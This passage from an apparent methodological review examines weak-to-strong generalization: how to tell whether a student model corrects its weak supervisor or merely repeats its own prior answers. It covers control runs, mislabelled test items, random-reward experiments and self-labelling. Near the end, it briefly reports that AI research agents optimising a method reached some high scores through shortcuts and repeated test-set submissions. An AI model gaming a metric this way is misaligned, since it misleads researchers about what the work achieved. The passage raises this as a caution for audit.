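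The paper reports total accuracy and PGR but does not break down accuracy by which source was wrong, so J cannot be calculated. It also does not compare the student with an untrained combination of the two models. The experiment had everything needed to test one such combination, which takes the strong model's answer on each test item if P(IK) is above 0.8 and the supervisor's answer otherwise. If that rule scored 90% on SciQ, training the student on the selected labels would have added little beyond removing the need to run the supervisor.

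## Items that both the supervisor and the prompted model got wrong

J leaves out items that the supervisor and the prompted strong model both got wrong. On a two-answer task, these are the only items where the student can't have copied a right answer from either source. They should therefore give the best evidence of correcting, but luck and faulty answer keys can also make a student look right.

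### Averages of wrong answers

Let s be the probability that the supervisor gives to the right answer, and p the probability that the prior gives it. If both sources are wrong on a two-answer item, s and p are both below 0.5. So for any weight k from 0 to 1,

(1 − k)s + kp < (1 − k) × 0.5 + k × 0.5 = 0.5

and the blended target is wrong too. The proof still holds if k changes from item to item, so even a perfect rule for deciding which source to trust would not help.

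The proof fails with three answers. Suppose the supervisor gives them probabilities of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and the prior gives (0.1, 0.4, 0.5). The equal average is (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), so the middle answer wins although neither source ranked it first. It wins for any k between 0.25 and 0.75. The right answer can win this way only if the sources rank different wrong answers above it, because a wrong answer that both rank above it will also rank above it in every average. It also requires soft probabilities, since rounding each source to its top answer would give the middle answer zero probability.

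Models that miss the same question often choose the same wrong answer. *FinExam-10K* (2026) reports that 17 models all missed 188 multiple-choice questions from finance exams. All 17 chose the same wrong option on only 41 of these questions, but on the median question about 81% of the models agreed. If that means 14 of the 17, two models picked at random would choose the same wrong option about 69% of the time. When the supervisor and the prompted model choose different wrong options, their average could still be right on some questions. On tests with more than two answer options, the untrained average of the two should therefore also be scored on the questions both got wrong.

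### Ruling out chance

On a two-answer task, the student may get one of these items right because it learned from the labels of other items, or because of random variation between training runs. It may also appear right only because the answer key is wrong.

To estimate how many of the corrections are due to luck, one can repeat the earlier check with training runs that differ in data as well as seed. This involves splitting the student's training items into two halves, training a student on the weak labels for each half, and counting the both-wrong items that both students get right. For example, if each student gets 30 of 100 such items right by independent luck, both should get the same item right about 9 times. If both get 25 of the same items right, luck explains few of the corrections.

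The comparison has to use the flip rate on items that both the supervisor and the prompted model got wrong, not an overall rate like the 10% from Goel and colleagues. Students trained on half the data may also be less stable than one trained on all of it. A correction that persists after retraining isn't necessarily due to the weak labels, since both students start from the same strong model and may share tendencies that any training would bring out.

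Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, used a baseline of this kind. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems, rewarding it for agreeing with the most common of its own 16 answers. Before training, the model's most common answer was wrong on 66 of 134 hard test problems. After 20 training steps, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. The test problems were not in the training run, so most of these corrections probably came from training on other problems. But the baseline accounts only for randomness in sampling answers, and variation between training runs could explain some of the corrections beyond it.

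### Wrong answer keys

Suppose the answer key is wrong on 20 of 1,000 test items, and both models answer all 20 correctly. Scoring against the key puts those 20 items in the both-wrong group. If both models also get 40 other items wrong, the group has 60 items, and a third of them do not belong there.

On those 20 items, the supervisor and the prompted model were in fact right, so a perfect student would repeat their answers, be marked wrong, and score only 67% in the group of 60. A student that scores 20%, or 12 of the 60, may have corrected 12 real errors, or it may have corrected none and made 12 new ones that were marked correct.

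The problem grows as models improve. Let e be the share of items with wrong keys, and let a and d be the shares of items that both models truly get right and truly get wrong. If key errors are unrelated to the models' answers, the proportion of the both-wrong group with bad keys is

ea / (ea + (1 − e)d)

With 2% of keys wrong, this is 11% when a is 0.6 and d is 0.1, but 31% when a is 0.9 and d is 0.04.

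Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured how often the original labels were wrong in 50,000 ImageNet photographs that people had relabelled. The rate was 11.1% overall, 28% among images that one standard classifier missed, and 61% among images that all 66 classifiers missed. For items that both of two models missed, the rate should be closer to 28%. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and unusually many bad labels, so the exact figures will not carry over to two-answer language tasks.

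Language benchmarks have similar problems, though the question itself is often defective. In *FinExam-10K*, 141 of the 188 questions that every model missed had incomplete context. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) inspected by hand every question that at least one of several leading models missed. In a sample of 200 questions from TabFact, which asks whether statements about tables are true, they corrected 3 answer keys and removed 27 badly written questions.

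Some of these shared failures are real errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reviewed the statistics exam questions that at most one model answered correctly. Two had wrong answer keys, and the others were difficult, depended on an image or referred to another question.

When models choose the same wrong answer on a test with many options, their agreement is a useful warning that the question may be defective. *From Small to Large* (2026) uses this agreement to flag possibly defective questions among the 107 medical questions that all twelve of its models missed. Agreement is useless as a warning on a two-answer task, because two models that are both wrong must give the same answer.

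Before reporting a student's accuracy on these items, researchers should therefore relabel the whole group by hand:

1. Mix the group with a random sample of items from the other three groups.
2. Ask at least two people to answer each item without seeing the key or any model's answer.
3. If they agree on an answer that contradicts the key, correct the key. On a two-answer task, the item then moves to the both-right group.
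4. Remove items that are ambiguous or incomplete.
5. Recompute the four groups and every accuracy, including the ceiling.

The random sample matters because wrong answer keys also distort the items on which the supervisor and the prior disagree. If only the supervisor is truly wrong, a wrong key makes it look as if only the prior is wrong, which affects J. If many keys in the sample are wrong, the whole test needs relabelling.

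### When other items can correct an error

Right answers that are not due to chance or errors in the answer key must come from what the student learned on other items. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* uses the condition outlined earlier, that wrongly labelled items have many correctly labelled neighbours, to bound the student's error.

Consider the items that share one true answer. Call an item good if its weak label is right and bad if it is wrong, and let α be the share of bad items, which must be below one half. Each item x has a neighbourhood N(x) of similar items, such as paraphrases. Let U be the set of good items that a student gets right while giving all their neighbours the same answer. Expansion, with constants c and q, means that for every student the training could produce,

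if P(U | good) > q, then P(N(U) | bad) > c × P(U | good)

If U contains more than a share q of the good items, its neighbours make up a share of the bad items more than c times as large as U's share of the good items. A student that is right on U also gives the right answer to those bad neighbours, even though their labels are wrong. To match the wrong labels, it would have to get similar good items wrong too, or give different answers to near-identical items.

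If the student also fits the weak labels reasonably well, and q is small enough, its true error is at most

disagreement with the weak labels + α(1 − 1.5c) + [2α / (1 − 2α)] × share of unstable items

where an unstable item is one whose neighbours do not all get the same answer from the student. When this total is below α, the student must be more accurate than its labels.

The paper's authors checked this on film reviews. Their weak supervisor was a rule that called a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", and negative if the reverse was true. The student was a linear classifier on frozen text embeddings. They estimated expansion using machine-written paraphrases, then computed a slightly tighter version of the bound:

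| True class | Error of the rule | Estimated c | Student's disagreement with the rule | Bound on the student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 29% | 37% | 35% |

Both results match the theory, which predicted correction for negative reviews but did not guarantee it for positive ones. The classifier had no prior answers to copy, so the improvement on negative reviews must have come from the labels of other reviews together with the pretrained embeddings.

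However, two classes are a small test, and the computed bounds left out the term for unstable items. The student's errors are also the worst of five runs. On average, the student did slightly better than the rule on positive reviews too (69.1% correct versus 67.1%), though the standard deviation across runs was 4.6 points. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025), a later application to images of cell nuclei, reports a bound of 0.32 and an actual error of 0.17.

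The theorem does not apply to the both-wrong group alone, because every label there is wrong and α would be 1. But a step in the proof gives a minimum number of corrections, and the theory allows any fixed source of labels, including a blended target rounded to 0 or 1. Suppose this target is wrong on 100 items with the same true answer, 60 that both the supervisor and the prompted model got wrong and 40 on which they disagreed. If expansion guarantees 60 corrections, at most 40 can be on the disputed items, so at least 20 must be on items that both got wrong.

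Other theories attribute correction to different conditions. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists a student with more capacity than its teacher, stronger or different regularization, and early stopping. Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analyse small image networks in *From Linear to Nonlinear* and find that, with abundant data, correction appears early in training but further training can undo it.

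The pattern of the wrong labels also matters. Wilson and colleagues flipped some of the true rewards for a smaller model's answers. With about 20% flipped at random, the expected training update pointed in the same direction as with true rewards, with an estimated cosine of 1.01 (sampling error can push the estimate above 1). When they flipped the same share by a rule based on answer length, the cosine fell to 0.29. With about 30% flipped by that rule, it was −0.13, so training would have moved the model slightly away from the truth. Errors that the supervisor and the prior share may often follow a common rule, in which case the model would learn the same mistake from labels on other items.

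### The limits of mixing two biased sources

A consistent estimator is one that converges on the truth as the amount of data grows. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, argue that mixing two biased sources generally cannot produce one. Their main assumptions are:

- Each answer depends on a hidden concept, such as a persona or a way of reading the task.
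- The strong model answers correctly within each concept but mixes the concepts in the wrong proportions.
- The weak labels have the right proportions, but the answers within each concept are distorted.
- The learner never observes the concepts, or the true answers for the target task.

They then train a student with one squared loss toward the weak labels and another toward the strong model's own answers. As with cross-entropy, this is equivalent to training toward a blend of the two. With unlimited data, the student converges on that blend, whose squared error is the expression in E₁, E₂ and C given earlier. (The paper prints different coefficients for two of the terms, apparently by mistake.) The error is zero only if the two sources' errors cancel exactly on every item, which cannot happen on a two-answer task because both sources' errors on an item are in the same direction.

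The result describes blended targets well, but it describes the student less well. It assumes a student flexible enough to reproduce the blend on every input, and such a student can't correct anything. Expansion describes the opposite case, in which the student can't fit the errors without a penalty, so the two theories don't conflict. Consistency is also stricter than accuracy. If the right answer is certain and the blend gives it a probability of 0.6, the blend is biased, but the right answer is still the most probable one.

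The assumption that the strong model is right within each concept is hardest to accept for items that both the supervisor and the prompted model got wrong. If it holds, the strong model has the right answer even though prompting did not elicit it. Somerstep and colleagues describe an idealised procedure for recovering that answer, which takes the proportions of the concepts from the weak labels and the answers from the strong model. In a small test, they sorted GPT-4o-mini's answers into clusters and trained it on the cluster closest to the weak labels. The model learned the intended persona without losing accuracy, whereas plain training on the weak labels made it less accurate. The procedure cannot recover the right answer if the strong model lacks the knowledge under every concept.

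### How self-labelling fixes shared errors in place

A student that trains on its own predictions can make a shared error harder to correct. Suppose the right answer is coded 1, the weak label is 0.4 and the prior prediction is 0.3. Weighting the label and a fixed prior equally gives a target of 0.35. The confidence loss instead rounds the student's current prediction to 0, which lowers the target to 0.20, further from the truth than either source. Labels on other items then have to raise the student's prediction from 0.20 to above 0.5. If they do, the target rises to 0.70 and the loss reinforces the correct answer.

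Taking a majority vote over many of the model's answers does not solve the problem. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes of a wrong majority on a two-answer question. Either the model's most likely answer is wrong, or it is right but the sample happens to favour the other one. Taking more samples helps only in the second case. If each sampled answer has a 40% chance of being right, the majority of 5 answers is wrong 68% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98%.

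Repeated training compounds the error. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that rewarding a popular wrong answer makes it more common in the next round of samples, and so makes the next majority larger. Wang and colleagues observed this in a small Qwen model that trained on its own majority answers to AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems. Nearly all the majority answers were wrong from the start. During training, the share of samples that agreed with the majority approached 100%, while accuracy fell to zero.

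Wilson and colleagues also trained on majority answers, but their model repaired some of its errors. Their run was short and used 256 varied problems per step, while Wang and colleagues' settings specified 240 passes over the same 30 problems. This fits Wilson and colleagues' view that wrong labels do the most damage when they share a pattern or when training repeats the same problems many times. The two experiments also differed in model size and problem difficulty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repetition.

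A shared error is hard to notice without outside labels, because a confident majority looks the same whether it is right or wrong, and so does agreement between the supervisor and the prior. In the invented test taken by X and Y, the supervisor and the prior agreed on 700 items and were both wrong on 100 of them. When there is no answer key, checking a random sample of the agreed items by hand would at least show how common shared errors are.

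## Control runs that show which source produced the gain

Sorting test items can show that a student answers much like its prior, but not why. This agreement is weak evidence of copying, because both models come from the same pretrained weights and tend to get the same items right. Suppose 70% of test items are easy, and any version of the strong model has a 95% chance of being right on each easy item and a 50% chance on each of the rest. Even a student that copies nothing will be right on 87% of the items that the prior got right and on only 59% of those it got wrong. The two will agree on 78% of items, compared with 70% for unrelated models of the same accuracy.

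Errors that the student shares with its supervisor are hard to interpret for the same reason. It is tempting to blame the weak labels for all of them, but that assumes the student would otherwise have got every one of those items right. Weak and strong models would share errors even if both had trained only on true labels, because some questions are hard for both and the models have quirks in common. The averages from Goel and colleagues bear this out. Their supervisor and comparison model both learned from true labels, and neither learned from the other. They missed 20.8% and 13.7% of test items, so unrelated errors would have overlapped on about 2.8% of items. The actual overlap was 10.8%. (Some tasks were harder than others for both models, which explains part of the excess.)

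Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CritICL*, found a similar pattern in the types of mistakes models make on mathematics problems. When they ranked these types by frequency, the ranking for three small Qwen models combined correlated at 0.91 with the ranking for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Correlations between the Qwen and Llama families were only 0.43 and 0.46. Choosing a supervisor from a different family might therefore reduce shared errors but would not remove them.

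Control runs rule out shared difficulty as the explanation for a difference between two students, because the students start from the same weights, take the same test and differ only in their training targets.

### The runs and what they would mean

Each run should use the same strong model, training questions, number of steps and set of random seeds. Only the targets change:

| Run | Training target | What a gain would mean |
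|---|---|---|
| Weak labels only | The weak labels (k = 0) | The labels are enough, though they may only have drawn out existing knowledge |
| Own predictions only | The prior predictions (k = 1) | That much of the gain does not require weak labels |
| Both | The blended target | Shows what each source adds to the other, when compared with the two runs above |
| Shuffled weak labels | The blend, with weak labels reassigned to random items | The gain comes from the prior, the questions or the answer format |
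| Substitute prior | The blend, with another model's equally accurate predictions in place of the prior's | Any second opinion of that quality would help |
| Range of weights | Blends with k between 0 and 1 | Both sources contribute, if accuracy peaks somewhere in between |
| Unknowable rule | Weak labels for a rule that the strong model cannot guess | The student learned the rule from the labels |

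The own-predictions run can leave the student unchanged. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient at the student's output is proportional to q − t, where q is its current probability and t is the target. If the target is the model's own probability under the same prompt, the difference is zero, so the student repeats its prior and gets the copy-only PGR. It can do better only if something else differs, for example if the experimenter rounds the targets, averages them over several prompts or trains a new output layer. The own-predictions run should include any such step that the blended run uses. Otherwise the effect of rounding, for example, will be attributed to the weak labels.

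Shuffling keeps the overall mix of weak labels but breaks their connection to the questions. If the supervisor gives both answers equally often, a shuffled label averages 0.5 on every item, and the blended target averages

(1 − k) × 0.5 + k × prior prediction

When k is above 0, the average target is on the same side of 0.5 as the prior, so a student that can't memorise the shuffled labels should end up with the prior's answers, but with less confidence. If it scores as well as a student trained on the real blend, the content of the weak labels made no measurable difference. When k = 0, the average target is 0.5 everywhere, and the student should drift toward guessing.

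A substitute prior should roughly match the strong model's own predictions in accuracy, confidence, and the number of errors it shares with the supervisor. Shared errors limit how much a blend can gain, and confidence determines which label the blend takes when the two sources disagree. If the substitute works as well as the strong model's own predictions, the gain probably comes from averaging two imperfect sources and doesn't depend on the model trusting itself.

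Trying a range of weights tests the earlier calculation that the best k is 1 when the supervisor misses every item that the prior misses. Researchers should report the results for every weight, because picking the best k requires true labels, and the best of ten blends on a test set will look better than it is.

One control uses a task whose labels follow a rule the strong model can't know in advance, so its prior answers can't explain a gain. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) built such a task by labeling whichever of two poems mentioned the sun as the better one, while asking the model only which poem was better. Training without outside labels did no better than guessing. Suppose, for illustration, that a weak supervisor got 75% on such a task and the ceiling was 95%. A copy-only run would score 50%, for a PGR of (50 − 75) / (95 − 75) =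 −1.25, so a positive PGR would have to come from the labels. But learning an arbitrary rule is different from correcting a supervisor on a subject the strong model knows something about, and a student could be good at one and poor at the other.

If the weak labels contribute to the blend, the student trained on both sources should beat the student trained only on its own predictions, mainly in the group where the prior answer was wrong and the weak label was right. The comparison should also include a plain average of the two models' predictions, with no training.

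### Dividing the PGR between two sources

In a hypothetical case, a student trained only on weak labels reaches a PGR of 0.35, one trained only on its own predictions reaches 0.55, and one trained on both reaches 0.70. Adding weak labels to the student's own predictions raises PGR by 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15, and adding its own predictions to the weak labels raises it by 0.70 − 0.35 = 0.35. These two gains account for 0.50 of the 0.70. The remaining 0.20 could come from either source, because whichever is added first supplies it.

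The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, averages what each source adds over both orders:

- Weak labels: (0.35 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.25
- Own predictions: (0.55 + 0.35) / 2 = 0.45

The shares add up to 0.70, but only by adopting the convention that a student with neither source scores 0. A PGR of 0 is the supervisor's accuracy, and there is no particular reason why a strong model without any training would have it. Suppose that the supervisor's accuracy is 70% and the ceiling is 90%. A model with an untrained output layer would guess, for a PGR of −1. A prompted model that was right 80% of the time would have a PGR of 0.5. The choice changes the answer a great deal:

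| Student with neither source | Its PGR | Share of weak labels | Share of own predictions | Total to divide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By convention, equal to the supervisor | 0 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Guesses | −1 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 1.70 |
| Gives its prompted answers | 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In the last row, the weak labels make the model worse when used alone (0.35 instead of 0.5) but better when added to its own predictions, and these two effects cancel. The 0.20 that "could come from either" also disappears. Relative to the prompted model, the combined effect of the two sources is larger than the sum of their separate effects.

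The amounts that each source adds when it comes last, 0.15 and 0.35, are the same in every row, so they are the safest figures to report. A Shapley split should always be reported with its baseline. The prompted model is the natural baseline for measuring what training added, even though it gives the weak labels less credit.

These figures are differences between training runs, so they are noisy. In this example, 0.15 in PGR is 3 points of accuracy. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 1 point between seeds, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, or 0.07 in PGR. Averaging each run over five seeds would reduce that to about 0.03.

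### Training with no outside labels

None of the published experiments below includes the full set of runs. Wen, Ankner and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, carried out a sophisticated version of the own-predictions run. Their method has a pretrained model label a set of questions for itself:

1. Give random labels to a few questions, usually eight.
2. Pick another question and give it the label that the model finds most likely, given all the other labels so far.
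3. Repair any contradictions, such as two different answers to one sum both marked as right.
4. Keep the new label if it improves a score, which rewards labels that the model can predict from one another and penalises contradictions. If it lowers the score, keep it only with a probability that falls as the search goes on.
5. Repeat, sometimes revisiting earlier labels, then fine-tune the model on the result.

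The tests used Llama 3 models, with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K (judging solutions to school mathematics problems) and 70 billion for TruthfulQA (judging claims about common misconceptions) and Alpaca (choosing the more helpful and harmless reply):

| Task | Zero-shot prompt | Trained on own labels | Trained on GPT-4o's labels | Trained on reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% |
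| TruthfulQA | 60% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | 50% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% (one person's label per item) |

So a student that beats its prompted accuracy by 30 points hasn't necessarily learned anything from a supervisor. The same is true of a student with a high PGR. On the team's fourth task, guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote, people got about 60% right, the model trained on its own labels got 79.7%, and the model trained on true labels got 80.5%. With people as the supervisor, PGR would be (79.7 − 60) / (80.5 − 60), or about 0.96, even though the model trained on none of their labels.

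The result of training a model on its own predictions depends on the self-training method. When the search started from the model's zero-shot predictions for every question, it often got stuck in a poor solution. An experimenter who trained directly on stored prior predictions might therefore have found little improvement and concluded that the weak labels were necessary. A run that uses the model's own predictions sets only a lower limit on what the strong model could do alone.

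The experiment also included something like the substitute prior. Wen, Ankner and colleagues compared the model's own labels with equally accurate labels whose errors were placed at random, using each set as examples in a prompt. The model's own labels gave substantially better results on every task, and the team suspected that this was because they matched the model's understanding of the task more closely. Equally accurate labels are evidently not always equally useful, so a substitute prior could do worse just because its errors are less familiar to the student. The GPT-4o column has a similar ambiguity, and the team did not match the accuracy of the labels in that comparison.

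In one comparison, the team trained reward models on 5,000 pairs of replies. Most scored close to chance on two difficult test sets, but a Claude 4 Sonnet model trained on high-quality human labels reached 66%. Those labels presumably gave the model information it could not easily have supplied itself.

The paper describes unsupervised elicitation as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization that ignores the weak supervision. That makes it a good test of one control run. But the team never trained a student on both its own labels and weak labels, so their results can't show what the weak labels would have added.

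### Relabelling by the student

EleutherAI tested self-relabelling within ordinary weak-to-strong training, using the same Qwen supervisor, Llama student and 21 informative datasets as its test of the confidence loss. After training a student on weak labels, they had it relabel its own training set, trained a fresh copy of the strong model on the new labels, and repeated the process once. If the student is more accurate than its supervisor on the training items, the new labels are better than the old ones, and even a copy that imitated them perfectly would do no worse than the first student.

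Two rounds did not consistently improve on the original student. This suggests that replacing weak labels with the student's improved answers adds little, at least for models of this size. The experiment isn't an own-predictions run, because the relabelling student had already learned from the weak labels and could pass on their errors.

Memorisation may have contributed to the result. The student relabelled items it had just trained on, and Goel and colleagues found that students corrected fewer of the supervisor's errors on such items than on new ones. A fairer trial would split the training set and relabel each half with a student trained on the other half. Wen, Ankner and colleagues did something similar in the large-scale version of their method, which relabels each part of the data with a model trained on the other parts.

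EleutherAI also trained simple classifiers on the strong model's internal activations and the weak labels, then used the classifiers' outputs as the new labels. Students trained on these labels did worse than plain weak-to-strong students on many datasets. EleutherAI warned that after many rounds of self-relabelling, a student might converge on whatever is most salient to it, even if that is unrelated to the task.

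### What random rewards can achieve

The best-known control of this kind comes from reinforcement learning. In the usual set-up, a model writes several answers to each question, a program scores each answer 1 or 0, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced the score with less informative ones, including a coin toss. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and improved under all of them:

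| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of the model's own 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
| A common answer of the model that was wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss produced nearly four fifths of the gain that the second row shows for training on the model's own predictions. An own-predictions run therefore needs an uninformative control as much as a weak-label run does.

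Rewards set by coin toss contain no information about which answers are correct. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that if the rewards don't depend on the answers, swapping the answer key for any other leaves the training run unchanged. Any improvement must therefore come from the model, the questions and the training procedure.

Part of the gain came from the model's existing habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code, and those answers were right more often than the others (60.9% against 35.0%). Training with random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. Prompting alone could produce much of the gain. Starting each answer with a sentence about solving the problem in Python raised accuracy by 15 points without training,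 and *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* (2025) reports a 19.4% improvement from a prompt of meaningless placeholder text. The starting accuracy of 49.4% therefore understated what the model could already do with a different prompt.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu made this criticism of seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. Most of the papers reported much lower accuracy for the starting model than standard evaluations did, and in quite a few cases the trained model scored below the starting model's correctly measured accuracy. A poor prompt can likewise inflate a weak-to-strong student's gain over its prior by making the prior look less accurate than it is.

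Researchers still disagree about the rest of the gain. Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, a part of the training algorithm that stops one update from raising a word's probability beyond a certain multiple of its current value. If the limit were 1.2 times, a word at 1% could rise only to 1.2%, while a word at 90% could rise all the way to 100%. Clipping could therefore favour whatever the model already tends to do. When the team removed it, random rewards gave no reliable gain, though some runs improved by chance.

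Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, attribute the gain to contamination, the presence of test problems in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer benchmark, Qwen's rate was zero. They also generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Training on these gave steady gains with correct rewards but not with random ones.

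Neither explanation seems complete. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated that the bias from clipping is too small to work as a learning signal, and found that random rewards also improved Llama and QwQ models. They suggest that accurate models benefit because they write fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded at random.

Mao and colleagues tested that idea with two versions of the open model OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when training had moved to more task-focused data. Both versions trained on identical stored answers with identical random rewards, in 16 runs each. With answers from the later version, the later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier version gained 2.9. With answers from the earlier version, they gained 4.5 and 0.6 points respectively. The number of wrong answers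 rewarded by chance was the same for both, so the difference must come from the model being trained. The test problems were synthetic, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation.

In another of their experiments, the training questions were strings of random tokens. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem, some runs still rose from 20.5% to as high as 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. These are the best of 32 runs, however, and random rewards are unreliable. Across twelve later versions of OLMo-2, their average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points for only three versions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on noisy rewards, calls the cause an open question because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models.

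These experiments are only an analogy for weak-to-strong training. Random rewards resemble shuffled weak labels, but the two kinds of training respond to noise differently. In this form of reinforcement learning, random pushes up and down largely cancel, which lets the model's existing tendencies strengthen. Under cross-entropy, shuffled labels on their own pull every answer toward 0.5, so there is no reason to expect a 21-point gain from them. The practical advice still applies. The conference summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends using uninformative rewards as a routine control and testing on several model families. Random rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo2 models in the original study, and *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped Llama on only two kinds of logic task.

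### Shuffled guidance in a prompt

*CritICL* (August 2026) has the clearest breakdown of where a gain came from, but it involves no training of the strong model. Wu, He and colleagues collected wrong answers from small models, then had GPT-4o-mini write a critique of each one and label the type of mistake. For each new question, they put up to five critiques in the strong model's prompt, choosing them to match the mistakes that models of its family make most often. They compared this with several prompts that lacked some part of the method. The results for Qwen2.5-72B on MATH, a benchmark with 5,000 test problems, were:

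| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Five solved problems | 80.5% |
| Wrong answers from small models, without critiques | 81.0% |
| Solved problems, retrieved in the same way as the critiques | 81.1% |
| Critiques not matched to types of mistake | 81.4% |
| Critiques retrieved with shuffled mistake labels | 81.6% |
| Full method | 84.0% |

The full method scored 3.5 points higher than a baseline given five solved problems. With shuffled labels, the gain was 1.1 points, so about a third of the full gain needed only critiques of some kind, and the other 2.4 points depended on matching critiques to the right mistakes. With 5,000 problems, 2.4 points is about three standard errors, even without comparing the answers problem by problem. Averaged over four benchmarks, the scores are 56.8% for five solved problems, 57.8% with shuffled labels and 59.9% for the full method. These averages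 are less trustworthy because they include AIME25, which has only 30 problems. A single run on it can only score a multiple of 1/30, or about 3.3 points, and none of the reported AIME25 scores is such a multiple.

The small models' mistakes helped the larger one, but they were not used as weak labels. Wu, He and colleagues used true answers to find the mistakes and a more capable model to explain them, and a weak supervisor could provide neither. A weak-to-strong version of the same ablation would shuffle the weak labels among training items and measure how much of the student's gain remained.

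## Methods tested where the strong model's own answers are poor

Another check is to apply the same training method to a task on which the prompted strong model does badly. A method that mostly repeats the strong model's prior answers should lose its gain, because few of those answers are right. If they are less accurate than the supervisor's, the student should even do worse than its supervisor. A method that learns from the weak labels should keep at least some of its gain.

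A gain can also disappear because the strong model knows little about the task, in which case its prompted answers are poor and no method could elicit much. In the checkpoint experiments of Yao and colleagues, the students were linear classifiers on top of a frozen strong model, so they had no prompted answers to copy. They still failed to beat the supervisor when the strong model was at an early stage of pretraining. Yao and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified setting, a model that starts from random weights learns almost nothing even from true labels. The check therefore needs a task on which the strong model answers poorly when prompted but does well after training on true labels.

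When prompted to judge GSM8K solutions, Llama 3 8B did no better than guessing, but it did well after training on reference labels. However, Wen, Ankner and colleagues got almost the same improvement from the model's own labels. A gain on a task where the model's prompted answers are poor may therefore come from knowledge that prompting didn't elicit, rather than from the supervisor. Only a task like their poem task, with a rule that the model can't guess, excludes that possibility.

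### AI agents that searched for better methods

The most direct result of this kind is a by-product of a project on automating research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked a team of AI agents to find better ways to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model, on labels from Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, which is about an eighth of the size. They chose this pair because the gap between the models was large, the supervisor did better than chance, and each fine-tuning run took less than two hours. There were three two-answer tasks, each with a second test set from a different source or difficulty level:

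| Task | Source of training items and first test set | Source of second test set |
|---|---|---|
| Chat: which reply is better? | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Mathematics: is this solution right? | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME competition problems, 2024 and 2025 |
| Code: is this program right? | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Harder problems from TACO |

For comparison, two members of the team spent seven days tuning four earlier methods:

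- plain training on weak labels
- training on only the confident weak labels
- unsupervised elicitation based on zero-shot answers
- critic training, in which the strong model learns to write critiques that help the supervisor

The best of these methods reached a PGR of 0.23 on chat. The team also tested the strong model with a highly optimised zero-shot prompt and no training. The PGR of that baseline is the same quantity as the copy-only PGR.

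The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that shared their findings and code. Each started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Their best method had a PGR of 0.97 on chat after five days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

That figure is probably too high an estimate for new chat data. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and got a PGR back each time, so the test set in effect served as a validation set, as Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. Some high scores in the project also came from shortcuts that used neither the weak labels nor the strong model's knowledge, so a high PGR needs an audit before anyone credits it to either source. Testing on other tasks is a useful safeguard. In later work on other problems, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found that optimising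 for a single benchmark did not produce results that generalised (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*).

### One method that failed on code

The team took two methods that the agents had developed on chat and applied them to mathematics and code. They allowed themselves to retune the settings but not to change the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the project, gives the results:

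| Method | PGR on mathematics | PGR on code |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second | 0.75 | No gain; the method made matters worse |

Wen, Qiu and colleagues say the second method failed because it relied heavily on the strong model's zero-shot predictions, which were much weaker on code than on mathematics. One would expect this pattern from a method that mostly repeats the strong model's prior answers, and the mathematics score alone would not have revealed the problem.

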